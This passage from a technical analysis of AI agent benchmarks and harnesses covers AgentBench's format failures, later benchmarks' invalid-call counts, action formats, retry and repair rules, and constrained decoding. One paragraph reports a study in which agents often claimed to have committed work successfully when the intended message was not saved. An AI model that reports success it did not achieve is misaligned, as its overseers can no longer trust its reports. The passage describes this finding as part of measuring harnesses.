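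Agents whose label was right did get such messages. In one run, Claude 2 forgot the backticks that MySQL requires around names containing spaces. It read the error, corrected the column name, failed again because the table name had the same problem, and succeeded on the third attempt. Because a mistake in the SQL used up only one turn while a missing label made the whole run fail, the database score depended far more on the label than a measure of database skills should.

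For the card game, Liu and colleagues blame the length of the instructions, which had to explain the rules as well as the output format. In the household and web-browsing tasks, they attribute the invalid actions to the many options available at each turn. A model had to pick one exactly, and many wrote something else.

### Rejected actions behind the turn limit

Turn limits were the most common reason for an incomplete run. They ended 33.4% of runs, averaged equally over the eight environments, compared with 24.1% for Invalid Format and Invalid Action together. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. They are probably right about the puzzles, where the agent only has to ask questions. In other environments, a run can reach the turn limit because the harness or the environment keeps rejecting what the agent does.

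In web shopping, for example, an agent could keep clicking buttons that don't exist until it ran out of turns, and the run would count as reaching the turn limit. The 0.0% for Invalid Action in that row therefore doesn't show that the agents clicked only available buttons.

A GPT-3.5-turbo run on a household task shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. The agent was at cabinet 1 when it tried to examine cabinet 2 without going there first. The game returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed. The model output an apology for the confusion, opened cabinet 1, closed it again and tried once more to examine cabinet 2, with the same result. It repeated this sequence several times, then tried to examine cabinet 2 three times in a row before the transcript ends.

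Liu and colleagues present this run as an example of a model losing track of its plan, but the harness may have contributed. When a household output was invalid, the harness was supposed to replace it with the permitted action whose wording was most similar, as measured by BLEU, a word-overlap score. "Examine cabinet 1" differs from "examine cabinet 2" by a single character, so a substitution made without notifying the model would explain the odd replies. According to the prompt, an invalid action would produce the reply "Nothing happened", but the model never received that reply.

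Three identical outputs in a row counted as a failure in this environment, and the definition of Task Limit Exceeded includes agents that keep repeating themselves. Under those rules, GPT-3.5-turbo's run should be classed as Task Limit Exceeded, although its problems began with an action the game did not permit.

The same repair rule makes the 64.1% for Invalid Action in the household tasks difficult to interpret. If the harness replaced every unusable output with a permitted action, hardly any run could end that way. It evidently didn't replace everything, since GPT-4's message about giving up on the soap got the reply "Nothing happens". Perhaps that message wasn't similar enough to any permitted command. GPT-4 then continued the task, so one invalid action was not enough to end a run, and it is unclear how many were. This is the largest figure for invalid output in AgentBench, and the one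 that most needs checking against the raw logs.

### The gap between commercial and open models

Open models completed far fewer runs than commercial ones:

| Ending | Commercial models | Open models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.5% | 39.1% | −22.4 |
| Invalid Format | 6.0% | 10.4% | +4.4 |
| Invalid Action | 4.6% | 13.6% | +9.0 |
| Turn limit | 24.9% | 36.9% | +12.0 |
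| Context limit | 3.0% | 0.0% | −3.0 |

More than half of the 22.4-point gap in completed runs (13.4 points) came from invalid formats and actions, which the harness or environment rejected. Turn limits account for another 12.0 points, and rejected actions may have contributed to some of those too. Context limits, which affected only commercial models, offset 3.0 points.

A better parser might not have closed half of the gap in ability, because a run it rescued could still have hit the turn limit or produced a wrong answer. Re-estimating the scores without format failures takes further assumptions. The difference in Invalid Action is also larger than the difference in Invalid Format, and choosing an action that isn't on the list can reflect confusion about the task as much as trouble with the format.

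The two tables don't fully agree either. Averaging the eight environments gives 13.6% for Invalid Format, while averaging the 27 models, with each group's rate weighted by its size, gives 9.1%. The two averages agree to within half a point for invalid actions, turn limits and context limits. The share of completed runs is about four points higher in the second average, so some runs may have been counted as Invalid Format in one table and Complete in the other. If so, the 4.4-point difference in Invalid Format between the groups could be too small.

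Format compliance may also explain some of AgentBench's stranger rankings. In web shopping, Llama 2 scored 5.6 with 70 billion parameters but 25.3 with 13 billion. CodeLlama, a Llama 2 model further trained on code, scored 52.1 with 34 billion and also completed many more runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with tasks that follow a fixed procedure, and note that the web shopping prompt laid out a template to follow. Code training could equally have made the models better at copying an exact output format. The overall score cannot separate these explanations, but a breakdown of each model's failed shopping runs would help.

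In the ICLR version of the AgentBench paper, Liu and colleagues favoured improving the model, writing that better instruction following could improve agent performance. That was sensible advice for developers, though testing a database harness with one retry would have been easier.

### Later scores with the cause left open

On 10 October 2025, Liu and colleagues' project introduced AgentBench FC, which replaces the earlier plain-text instructions with function-calling prompts. It works with AgentRL, a framework for training agents by reinforcement learning.

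A third-party AgentBench leaderboard shows some surprising scores for the new edition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 58.9%, just behind an AgentRL-trained Qwen2.5 model with only 3 billion parameters, which has 60.0%. The top score, 70.4%, belongs to a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on AgentBench FC's own environments. Such training teaches a model the tools and the expected call format along with the tasks, so the ranking is a poor guide to general ability. The scores are also self-reported and not independently verified, and a success rate alone doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were invalid calls.

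The same uncertainty affects a result in *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether agents improve when the prompt contains their own recent successes. The tasks involve databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs, three kinds of environment also used in AgentBench. With no earlier runs in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 19% of the database tasks. One successful run raised this to 41%, four to 73%, and 64 to only 78%.

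| Successful runs in the prompt | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% | Out of memory |
| 64 | 78% | 44% | Out of memory |

A successful run shows the agent how to solve a similar task, but it also shows several actions in the form that the parser accepts. Zheng and colleagues treat the gain as learning from experience. The steep rise after one to four examples occurred in the kind of environment where AgentBench's format failures were concentrated, so it is also consistent with the model learning how to write a call. Testing examples with the right format but irrelevant SQL would separate the two effects, as would counting malformed calls at each number of examples.

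### Calls in the right form at the wrong time

Later benchmarks that do count invalid calls suggest that the typical error has changed, at least for strong models. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 381 travel-planning queries and a library of tools with different prices, and the models had to reach each answer as cheaply as possible. Some tools form a chain in which each needs the output of the one before. The first identifies the user's preferences, the next searches for candidates, further ones filter them, and the last selects one. Other tools combine several of these steps into one call.

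The prompt told the models to make each call directly instead of printing it as text, which implies native function calling. Qian and colleagues then reported the percentage of all calls that were invalid, and counted two kinds of error separately:

| Model | Invalid share of calls | Wrong names or parameters | Calls made too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |
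| Qwen3-8B | 0.72% | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91% | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.73% | 19 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.22% | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.04% | 0 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 19.96% | 1 | 318 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21.26% | 6 | 314 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.50% | 19 | 347 |

(GPT-5's share should probably be 0.1%, since it made about 1,000 calls and one was invalid.)

Across the ten models, 1,093 of the 1,142 invalid calls (about 96%) were to a tool whose inputs the agent did not have yet. For instance, an agent would search for destinations and then skip the first filter and call the second. These calls had a usable form but were disallowed actions, and the prompt had spelled out the correct order. A more tolerant parser would barely have changed GPT-4o's 20%, which is mostly evidence that the model failed to keep track of which steps it had completed.

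The errors can return when tasks are longer and there are more tools to choose from. When Qian and colleagues lengthened the tasks from five steps to eight, the number of tools also grew from 90 to 216. GPT-5's invalid share rose to 1.80%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 0.00% to 0.01%. The result doesn't show whether the longer tasks or the additional tools were responsible.

CostBench ignores invalid calls when it compares the agent's route with the cheapest one, so they don't count as planning errors. It also excludes runs that never reached the goal, which may be the runs that invalid calls damaged most. GPT-4o's 90.29% for task completion, for example, covers only runs that reached the goal, so it isn't evidence that the model's many invalid calls were harmless.

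*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) returned to plain-text actions. It has 1,600 office tasks, in seven languages, in which an agent must edit spreadsheets, write emails or manage a calendar. At each step, the model must reply with a single JSON action and nothing else. If the reply contains no JSON, the harness sends a reminder and lets the model try again. It counts a malformed action only if the second attempt also fails, and the run still continues, up to a limit of 30 steps.

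In the table, success means that the agent completed the task and left all unrelated files unchanged:

| Model | Success | Malformed actions per task | Runs that hit the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 0.40 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 0.60 | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.0% | 0.75 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.90 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.6% | 1.70 | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.1% | 2.60 | 34% |
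| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 4.50 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.6% | 4.80 | 55% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 10.8% | 5.10 | 58% |

Weaker models produced more malformed actions without exception. EuroLLM-9B averaged 5.10 per task, and since each task had at most 30 steps, at least one step in six was still malformed after a reminder. The strongest models also produced some malformed actions. An average of 0.40 per task is high for a model that had two chances each time to write a short piece of JSON.

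Some of these errors may have come from the test itself. The examples in the prompt put single quotes around names and values, as Python does, but standard JSON requires double quotes. A strict decoder would reject a reply that copied the examples exactly, though the harness may well accept both kinds of quotes. The test also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and a reply cut off at that limit might not contain a complete action.

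Malformed actions were nevertheless a minor cause of failure for the stronger models. Ranaldi and colleagues sorted every failed run into one of five classes: wrong output, changes to unrelated files, reaching the step limit, a loop of malformed actions, or an execution error. Wrong output was the largest class for the stronger models. The smallest models most often failed by reaching the step limit, which accounted for up to 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. Because each run received only one label, a run full of malformed actions could still be classified as a step-limit failure, as in AgentBench.

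Two further checks help with that ambiguity. Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 failed runs by hand and attributed 9.6% of them to "schema violations". Their definition includes prose and code fences as well as missing arguments, so it also covers malformed calls. They also raised the step limit from 30 to 50. The 20 extra steps were about four times the number EuroLLM-9B had lost to malformed actions, but its success rate rose by only 1.1 points, so lost steps explain little of its poor score. The model's poor instruction-following probably causes both the malformed actions and the failures.

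### Comparisons that do not hold across years

It would be easy to put these results in a row and see invalid calls fading away between 2023 and 2026. The benchmarks measured different things, however:

| Benchmark | How the agent writes an action | What the figure counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Plain text with a thought | Runs that ended in an invalid format or action | Share of runs |
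| CostBench | Native function calls | Wrong names or parameters, and calls made too early | Share of calls |
| WorldBench | JSON as text | Replies without usable JSON after one retry | Average number per task |

A single malformed answer also ended a database run in AgentBench, while in WorldBench it uses up a step only if the retry fails too. A model that made formatting errors at the same rate in both would therefore have far fewer WorldBench runs end because of them. WorldBench's figure leaves out the errors that the reminder fixed, so the error rate on first attempts is at least as high as the reported rate and probably higher.

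Comparing error counts directly across benchmarks can be misleading. GPT-5 made one invalid call in CostBench's five-step tasks but averaged 0.60 malformed actions per task in WorldBench, less than a year later. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had become worse at writing calls, because CostBench used native function calls while WorldBench asked for JSON as text. The benchmarks also had different tasks and defined errors differently.

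None of AgentBench's 27 models appears in CostBench or WorldBench, so there is no common model for adjusting for the change of harness. AgentBench's two editions don't show a trend either, because the original overall score is a weighted average, on which GPT-4 reached 4.01, while the function-calling edition's leaderboard uses percentages. Some of the leading models on that leaderboard had also trained on the environments.

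Comparisons between models within one benchmark are much safer because every model runs in the same harness, but they support a narrower conclusion. By 2025, the best models with native function calling rarely got names or parameters wrong, probably partly because they were trained on function calls. In 2026, the stronger models in WorldBench failed mainly because their output was wrong. Smaller models still had trouble with the form of an action.

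A tester could measure the change since 2023 directly, because the older versions of AgentBench remain available as v0.1 and v0.2, according to Liu and colleagues' project page. The tester would run a current model through the original database tasks with the strict parser unchanged, then repeat the runs with one retry. The first runs would show how much of the 53.3% was due to the models of the time, and the second would show how much the missing retry still matters.

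## Choosing the action format and responding to a rejected call

Many AgentBench database runs ended because a label was missing and the harness allowed no retry. The label requirement and the retry rule are both part of the harness, so a tester can change them without changing the model. The action format determines which mistakes are easy to make, and the response to a rejected call determines how much each mistake affects the run.

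### What each format makes easy to get wrong

When actions are written as labelled text, a model can leave out a label or write one by accident. LangChain's harness stops generation when the model writes "Observation:", so an agent emailing a lab report that contains this label would stop in the middle of the message. If the email tool accepts plain text, the harness then sends the incomplete email without reporting an error.

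JSON puts quotation marks around every piece of text, but any quotation mark, backslash or line break inside the text then needs escaping. An airport code contains none of these, whereas a Python program is full of them. Aider's *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024), from the developer of an open-source coding assistant, shows a line that GPT-4o produced when it had to return its code as JSON:

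```python
lyrics.append(f'There'll be {i - 1} green bottles hanging on the wall.')
```

The apostrophe ends the Python string too early. Python needs a backslash before it, and JSON needs that backslash doubled. The JSON is valid, so the call passes every format check, and the error appears only when Python runs the file.

An agent can also write its actions as code that calls the tools as functions. The travel agent could compare three days in one action:

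```python
for day in ["2026-11-11", "2026-11-12", "2026-11-13"]:
    print(search_flights("LIS", "OSL", day, 2))
```

With JSON, this would usually take three calls. The drawback of using a program is that it can fail halfway. If it books flights instead of searching for them and crashes on the third, the first two bookings stand. A tester therefore has to log both the program and each call inside it.

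Shell commands need no declared tools, but the shell often gives little feedback. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-agent* that agents struggled to edit files with commands such as `sed`, which changes text without showing the result. Many successful commands print nothing, so the SWE-agent harness notifies the model when a command has run without output.

File edits add another source of error, because the model has to identify the text to replace. In a find-and-replace format it must copy the old lines exactly, and in a line-number format it must give the right range. Returning the whole file avoids both problems but takes longer and costs more.

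### Code compared with JSON and text

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, compared three formats on 17 models. The models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful. In the main test, each model had ten turns to solve each of 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with no worked examples in the prompt. These are some of the success rates:

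| Model | Code | JSON | Labelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, counting two three-way ties, one of them at 0%. The later GPT-4 averaged 5.5 turns with code, 7.6 with JSON and 7.7 with text.

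The gain from using code could come from familiarity with Python or from the ability to combine tools. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which every action was a single tool call, where loops and variables couldn't help. For most models, code still did as well as the other formats or better, but its advantage was smaller. Much of the gain on the longer tasks therefore probably came from combining calls. JSON was consistently the weakest format for open models but did reasonably well for commercial ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commercial models had been specifically trained to use it. Many more models now have such training, so the 2024 ranking may no longer hold.

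### Measuring file edits

SWE-agent gives the model an `edit` command that replaces a range of lines and then displays the updated file. Before saving an edit, the harness runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as wrong indentation. If the edit introduces a serious error, the harness discards the edit, shows the model the error and asks it to try again.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested this design with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real bugs in Python packages from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The agent fixed 18.0% of the bugs with the checked edit command, 15.0% without the check, and 10.3% with no edit command at all. The nine-bug difference from adding the check could be chance, but the 23-bug difference between the checked command and no edit command is much stronger evidence of a real effect.

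On the full benchmark, 51.7% of the 2,294 runs had at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Treating retries as independent would therefore have been far too optimistic. The drop doesn't prove that the first failure made the next attempt worse, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both times.

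An edit that the linter rejects is a disallowed action. Without the linter, the same edit would count as a valid call and leave broken code in the file. Adding the linter can therefore raise both the invalid-call rate and the success rate.

In July 2023, Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* compared four formats on 133 Python exercises. Returning the whole file as plain text worked best, and function calls did worse for every model. GPT-3.5 often called a nonexistent function named "python" and put an entire program where the arguments belonged.

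A year later the models could reliably produce valid JSON, but Aider still found that most wrote worse code when they had to return it in JSON. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024), a blog post about the experiment, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rates as 60.5% with plain text and 54.1% with JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 dropped from 60.6% to 51.1%, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o barely changed. Claude avoided syntax errors in both formats, so escaping mistakes can't explain its lower score. Aider's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that the JSON format distracts the model from the programming problem.

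The format can also change what the model writes. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 refactoring tasks designed to elicit comments such as "add logic here" instead of code. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with find-and-replace blocks and did much better with unified diffs, a standard notation for changes to a file. A parser would have accepted many of the lazy edits, so measuring only format compliance would have missed the difference.

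More recent figures come from Aider's leaderboard of 225 exercises in six programming languages. As Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains, a model that fails the first attempt sees the test results and gets a second. The runs below date from May to August 2025:

| Model | Exercises with no malformed reply | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 86.7% | 81.3% |
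| o3-pro (high) | 97.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version, extended thinking) | 99.6% | 83.1% |
| o3 (high) | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| o3 (high) with GPT-4.1 as editor | 100.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 (no thinking) | 98.7% | 70.7% |

GPT-5 at high effort scored highest but was one of the least reliable models at formatting edits. It produced malformed replies in 19 exercises and failed 27 in all, so perfect formatting could have raised its score by at most 8.4 points. Claude Opus 4 scored lower almost entirely because of the code it wrote, since perfect formatting could have added at most 1.3 points.

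Aider also tested a setup in which o3 worked out the solution and GPT-4.1 wrote the edits. No reply was malformed, but the pair solved seven fewer exercises than o3 alone. One run of each is too few to show that the split was harmful, but the score did not improve with the formatting.

*SWE-Edit* (2026) uses the same idea. The main agent describes a change in plain language, and a smaller, cheaper model edits the file. The main agent no longer has to write find-and-replace commands, but testers have to log both models because the editor can misunderstand an instruction and still make a correctly formatted edit.

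### Ending the run, retrying or returning an error

The simplest rule is to end the run at the first invalid call. This suits a deployment test if the real system would also stop there, but it can distort the score in a capability test, as it did in AgentBench's database tasks.

In a silent retry, the harness discards the output and sends the same prompt again. The failed call never enters the model's context, so the model can't copy it later. The retry can succeed only if the model writes something different, which is least likely at temperature 0, though in 2023 Aider found that OpenAI's models gave several different answers to identical requests even at that setting. A different output can still be invalid, so the benefit depends on how often the second attempt also fails.

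Returning an error message shows the model what went wrong. SWE-agent does this for malformed calls and prompts the model again until it produces a valid one. It then removes all the old error messages except the first to keep the record short. A model that never produces a valid call could continue until the run exhausts its budget, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues set at four dollars.

A precise error message seems likely to help more than a vague one. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, designed a controlled experiment to find out. They gave a model the same tools in three ways:

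- descriptions in ordinary prose;
- JSON schemas;
- JSON schemas, plus error messages that named the faulty field and what it should contain.

They generated the prose and the schemas from the same specification, so neither contained extra information. The agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, settings and code within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. These are the average counts per run:

| Condition | Calls that broke the tool's rules | Valid calls that failed when run | Valid but unhelpful calls | Tasks solved |
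|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Schemas | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | 0% |
| Schemas and detailed errors | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | 0% |

The schemas reduced rule-breaking calls by 31%, but unhelpful calls more than tripled, so the total across the three kinds of bad call barely changed, from 6.86 per run with prose to 6.75 with schemas. The average limit was seven steps, and the model wasted almost every step in all three conditions.

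The detailed error messages made no measurable difference, but this pilot was a poor test of them. Sigdel and Baral used eight tasks and one model with half a billion parameters, which solved none of them. Running three random seeds may have added little, since decoding was deterministic. A model that can solve some of the tasks might benefit from being told which field to fix. The experiment does show why a fall in invalid calls alone doesn't prove that an interface has improved.

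### Checking the call and asking again

A harness can also use a rejected call to narrow the choice of tools. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Try, Check and Retry*, developed such a method for agents with many tools. It works in three stages:

1. A keyword search picks up to five tools that look relevant. The harness puts each one in a separate group with some of the remaining tools, and makes one more group from all the selected tools. The model proposes a call, or no call, for each group.
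2. A rule-based validator rejects any call with a schema violation.
3. The harness shows the model only the tools whose calls survived and asks for a final answer.

If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of calls that passed the check, the final prompt contains the tools

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{retry}} = \{t \mid (t,\alpha) \in \mathcal{V}\},$$

where $t$ is a tool and $\alpha$ its arguments. The model chooses again from this shorter list. It doesn't receive an error message about the calls that failed.

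Chen and colleagues tested the method on two function-calling benchmarks, adding irrelevant tools until each query came with 20. The average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.48% to 54.58%, close to the 57.40% it reached when given only the correct tools. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 11.45 points and the 7-billion one gained 4.11. With the benchmarks' original, shorter tool lists, all three gained less than five points.

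On one of the benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 53.54% without the method and 64.77% with it. When Chen and colleagues removed the validator, the score fell to 52.24%. Without the final question, it fell to 5.26%, probably because several calls can fit their schemas and the validator doesn't check which one answers the user's request.

The method can take seven model calls to produce one tool call, six for the groups and one for the final choice. Chen and colleagues tested only single-step tasks, so it is unclear whether the gains would last over a long run. A score obtained with this method also reflects both the model and the method, so another laboratory can't compare it with the model's score in a plain harness.

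### When a repair changes the action

Repairing a call avoids another request to the model. Some repairs are safe because the output has only one plausible meaning. A harness can remove a code fence around valid JSON, or turn the text `"2"` into the integer 2 when the schema requires an integer.

Other repairs require a guess. Suppose the travel agent has the right date, 12 November, but writes it as `12/11/2026` instead of `2026-11-12`. A harness that assumes the American order would search for flights on 11 December. The site would return a normal list, and anyone who read only the executed call would conclude that the model had misread the request, when its only error was the date format.

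Guessing what a malformed call was meant to do is more dangerous when the action is hard to undo. If a token limit cuts off a deletion command after `/reports/2026`, a harness could close the quotation mark and bracket to make valid JSON. But the model may have been about to write `/reports/2026/drafts`, and the repaired call would then delete the whole 2026 folder instead of only the drafts. The AgentBench rule that replaced rejected household commands with similar permitted ones also risked running actions the model didn't intend, but only in a simulation.

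Counting repaired calls as clean also hides the model's unreliability from anyone who plans to use it in a stricter harness. The tester should therefore report the invalid-call rate before repair and the success rate with and without repairs.

A correct call can also change before it reaches the program. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies this problem. A shell command may pass through the harness, a wrapper, the shell and the operating system, and each may interpret the text again. For example, the model may write `console.log("test")` but the program may receive `console.log(test)`, which has a different meaning.

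To measure such changes safely, they replayed recorded commands to a substitute program that reported what it received instead of running them. They then used the receiver's parser to check whether the meaning had changed, because two different strings can represent the same action.

Their main sample contained 47,828 shell calls from six developers at one company, who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on Windows. Of these, 11,982 contained features that put them at risk, such as backslashes, quotation marks or long text. The path changed 1,199 of the calls at risk, or 10.0%, about 2.5% of all calls. Among the at-risk calls made with Claude Code's Bash tool, the rate was 12.0%.

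When the Bash tool altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, 306 were correct when the model wrote them, but the agent received each error as if its own text were at fault.

These rates describe correct calls that software altered, and they show that an agent can't be relied on to notice the change. In one test, 13 models each tried three times to commit work with a message containing quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but only one of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent claiming success. The rates don't measure how often a deliberate repair goes wrong.

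The problem depends heavily on the platform and harness. On Linux, Yang, Li and colleagues found no altered commands in more than 160,000 Codex calls where the harness passed the command directly to the shell as an argument. But harnesses that typed commands into an interactive terminal altered some of them, including commands in 137 of 4,356 scored runs on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

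Such changes can reverse a ranking. On 135 chains of tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 when both sent JSON arguments directly. Through one of the Windows PowerShell setups, Qwen solved two fewer than Hermes-3. After a repair to that setup, Qwen solved five more.

Yang, Li and colleagues propose a repair called INTACT, which sends the original command by a route that won't reinterpret it, such as a file, rather than guessing what the model meant. If no such route exists, INTACT refuses the command. This recovered 79.2% of the benchmark failures that involved a changed call. The researchers have a stake in the result, since INTACT is part of a commercial product, but it is sensible for any harness to either run the call as written or report that it didn't run.

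### Choices and their effect on the score

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent write code | One action can combine several tools | A program may stop halfway, after some calls have taken effect | May rise because the agent needs fewer turns |
| Use plain text for code and file contents | No escaping | The harness needs its own parser | May rise for models that write worse code inside JSON |
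| Check edits before saving them | Broken code stays out of the file | More rejected calls | Success and the invalid-call rate may both rise |
| Give edits to a second model | The main agent doesn't have to format them | Another model to run and log | Measures two models together |
| Describe tools with schemas | Fewer calls that break the rules | Valid calls may still be useless | May not change at all |
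| End the run at the first invalid call | Simple and strict | Loses runs that a retry could save | Mixes ability with format compliance |
| Retry silently | Keeps failed calls out of the record | Extra model calls, and the error may recur | Rises, but hides first failures unless the log includes them |
| Return an error message | The model can correct itself | Uses up turns or budget | Includes the ability to recover from errors |
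| Check several proposals and ask again | Helps small models choose among many tools | Up to seven model calls for one tool call | Measures the model and the method together |
| Make only unambiguous repairs | Saves usable calls cheaply | Someone has to define the permitted repairs | Needs reporting with and without repairs |
| Guess what a broken call meant | Keeps the run going | May execute something the model didn't ask for | May rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model |
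| Refuse calls that the harness can't deliver unchanged | Prevents silent changes | Some correct calls never run | Refusals are failures of the harness, so they need a separate count |

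## Constrained decoding: forcing output to fit the schema

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing a call, whereas a harness can repair or reject a malformed call only afterward. At each generation step, the decoder blocks every token that could not lead to an output allowed by a grammar or schema. The model can no longer write "two" where the flight-search schema requires an integer, or call `find_flights` when no tool has that name, but it can still enter the wrong date.

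### From a schema to a mask

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software picks one. Constrained decoding changes this process as follows:

1. Before generation starts, a compiler turns the schema into a grammar or an automaton, a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them.
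2. As the model writes, the engine tracks which state the output has reached. After `"passengers": `, for example, the state records that an integer must follow.
3. The engine checks which tokens would leave an output that can still be completed validly. It builds a mask $m(v)$, which is 1 for each of those tokens and 0 for all others.
4. It sets the probability of the blocked tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
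5. It samples a token from the rescaled probabilities, updates the state and returns to step 3. Generation ends when the grammar permits the end-of-output token and the engine samples it.

If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, the engine samples from

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)\,m(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,m(u)}.$$

So $p'(v)$ is proportional to $p(v)\,m(v)$. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced the masking step through SGLang, an open-source serving engine. SGLang sets each blocked token's score to minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities, which makes the token's probability exactly zero.

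Suppose the travel agent has written `"passengers": ` and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a quotation mark, which would begin the word "two", 0.36 to `2`, and 0.04 to `1`. The mask blocks the quotation mark, which makes this schema violation impossible. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.40, so `2` now has a probability of 0.36/0.40 = 90% and `1` has 10%. The call will probably contain 2, the number the user gave.

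Constrained decoding slows generation a little. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the generation speed of two 8-billion-parameter models on vLLM with and without a JSON constraint. Generation was 1.05 to 1.27 times as fast without the constraint as with it, depending on the model and the number of simultaneous requests. Verma had expected it to be at least twice as fast.

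### Nested brackets and tokens that cross boundaries

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. That is enough for the flight search, which has one pair of braces and four known fields, but not for JSON in general, where objects can contain objects to any depth and each opening bracket needs its own closing bracket. An automaton with 100 states cannot distinguish 101 depths of nesting, so at some depth it could no longer track how many brackets are still open.

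The usual way to handle nesting of any depth is to use a context-free grammar. To follow one, the engine adds a stack to the automaton. It puts each opening bracket on the stack and removes it when the matching bracket closes. A tool needs this if, for example, one of its arguments is a folder that can contain other folders. Li and colleagues describe XGrammar, the engine behind SGLang's masks, as compiling schemas to a finite-state machine, whereas Verma describes it as working with context-free grammars. Only the second method could handle unlimited nesting, but both would produce the same mask for a flat schema.

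A separate problem is that tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. A JSON grammar treats a quotation mark and the comma after it as two symbols, but many vocabularies have a single token for both. When the travel agent has written `"destination": "OSL`, the model may put most of its probability on that combined token. The engine has to check the token character by character. The quotation mark closes the string, and the comma is allowed because the date is still to come. The engine has to block a token that combines the quotation mark with a closing brace, because the object would end without its required date.

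A simpler engine might accept only tokens that match exactly one symbol. It would block a token that combines a quotation mark and a comma, and make the model write the two separately. The resulting text is the same, but the model has rarely seen text split that way, which can make its later predictions worse. Harnesses create the same problem when they write the start of a call themselves and stop where the model would have used a longer token.

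### How masking changes the odds

Masking guarantees a valid output, but it doesn't preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to the valid outputs. Suppose a harness has only two tools, `search_hotels` and `find_flights`, and the user wants a flight. The model tends to write `search_flights`, which doesn't exist. Its first token is `search` 90% of the time and `find` 10% of the time. After `search`, it continues with `_flights` 99% of the time and `_hotels` 1% of the time. After `find`, it always continues with `_flights`.

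| Output | Without constraint | Masking each token | Model's distribution, given a valid name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_flights` (does not exist) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| `search_hotels` | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| `find_flights` | 10% | 10% | 92% |

At the first step, the mask blocks neither token because each begins a valid name, so the engine picks `search` 90% of the time. The mask then blocks `_flights`, leaving only `_hotels`. Masking therefore produces a call to `search_hotels` 90% of the time, although the model without the mask was eleven times as likely to write `find_flights` as `search_hotels`.

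The last column is the distribution that someone would probably expect from "the model, restricted to valid names". If $P(x)$ is the probability that the unconstrained model writes the complete output $x$, and $L$ is the set of valid outputs, this distribution is

$$P(x \mid L) = \frac{P(x)}{\sum_{y \in L} P(y)}.$$

Masking produces a different one. Let $Z_t$ be the share of probability that the mask leaves at step $t$. The engine divides by $Z_t$ at every step, so the probability of a valid output becomes

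$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)}{\prod_t Z_t}.$$

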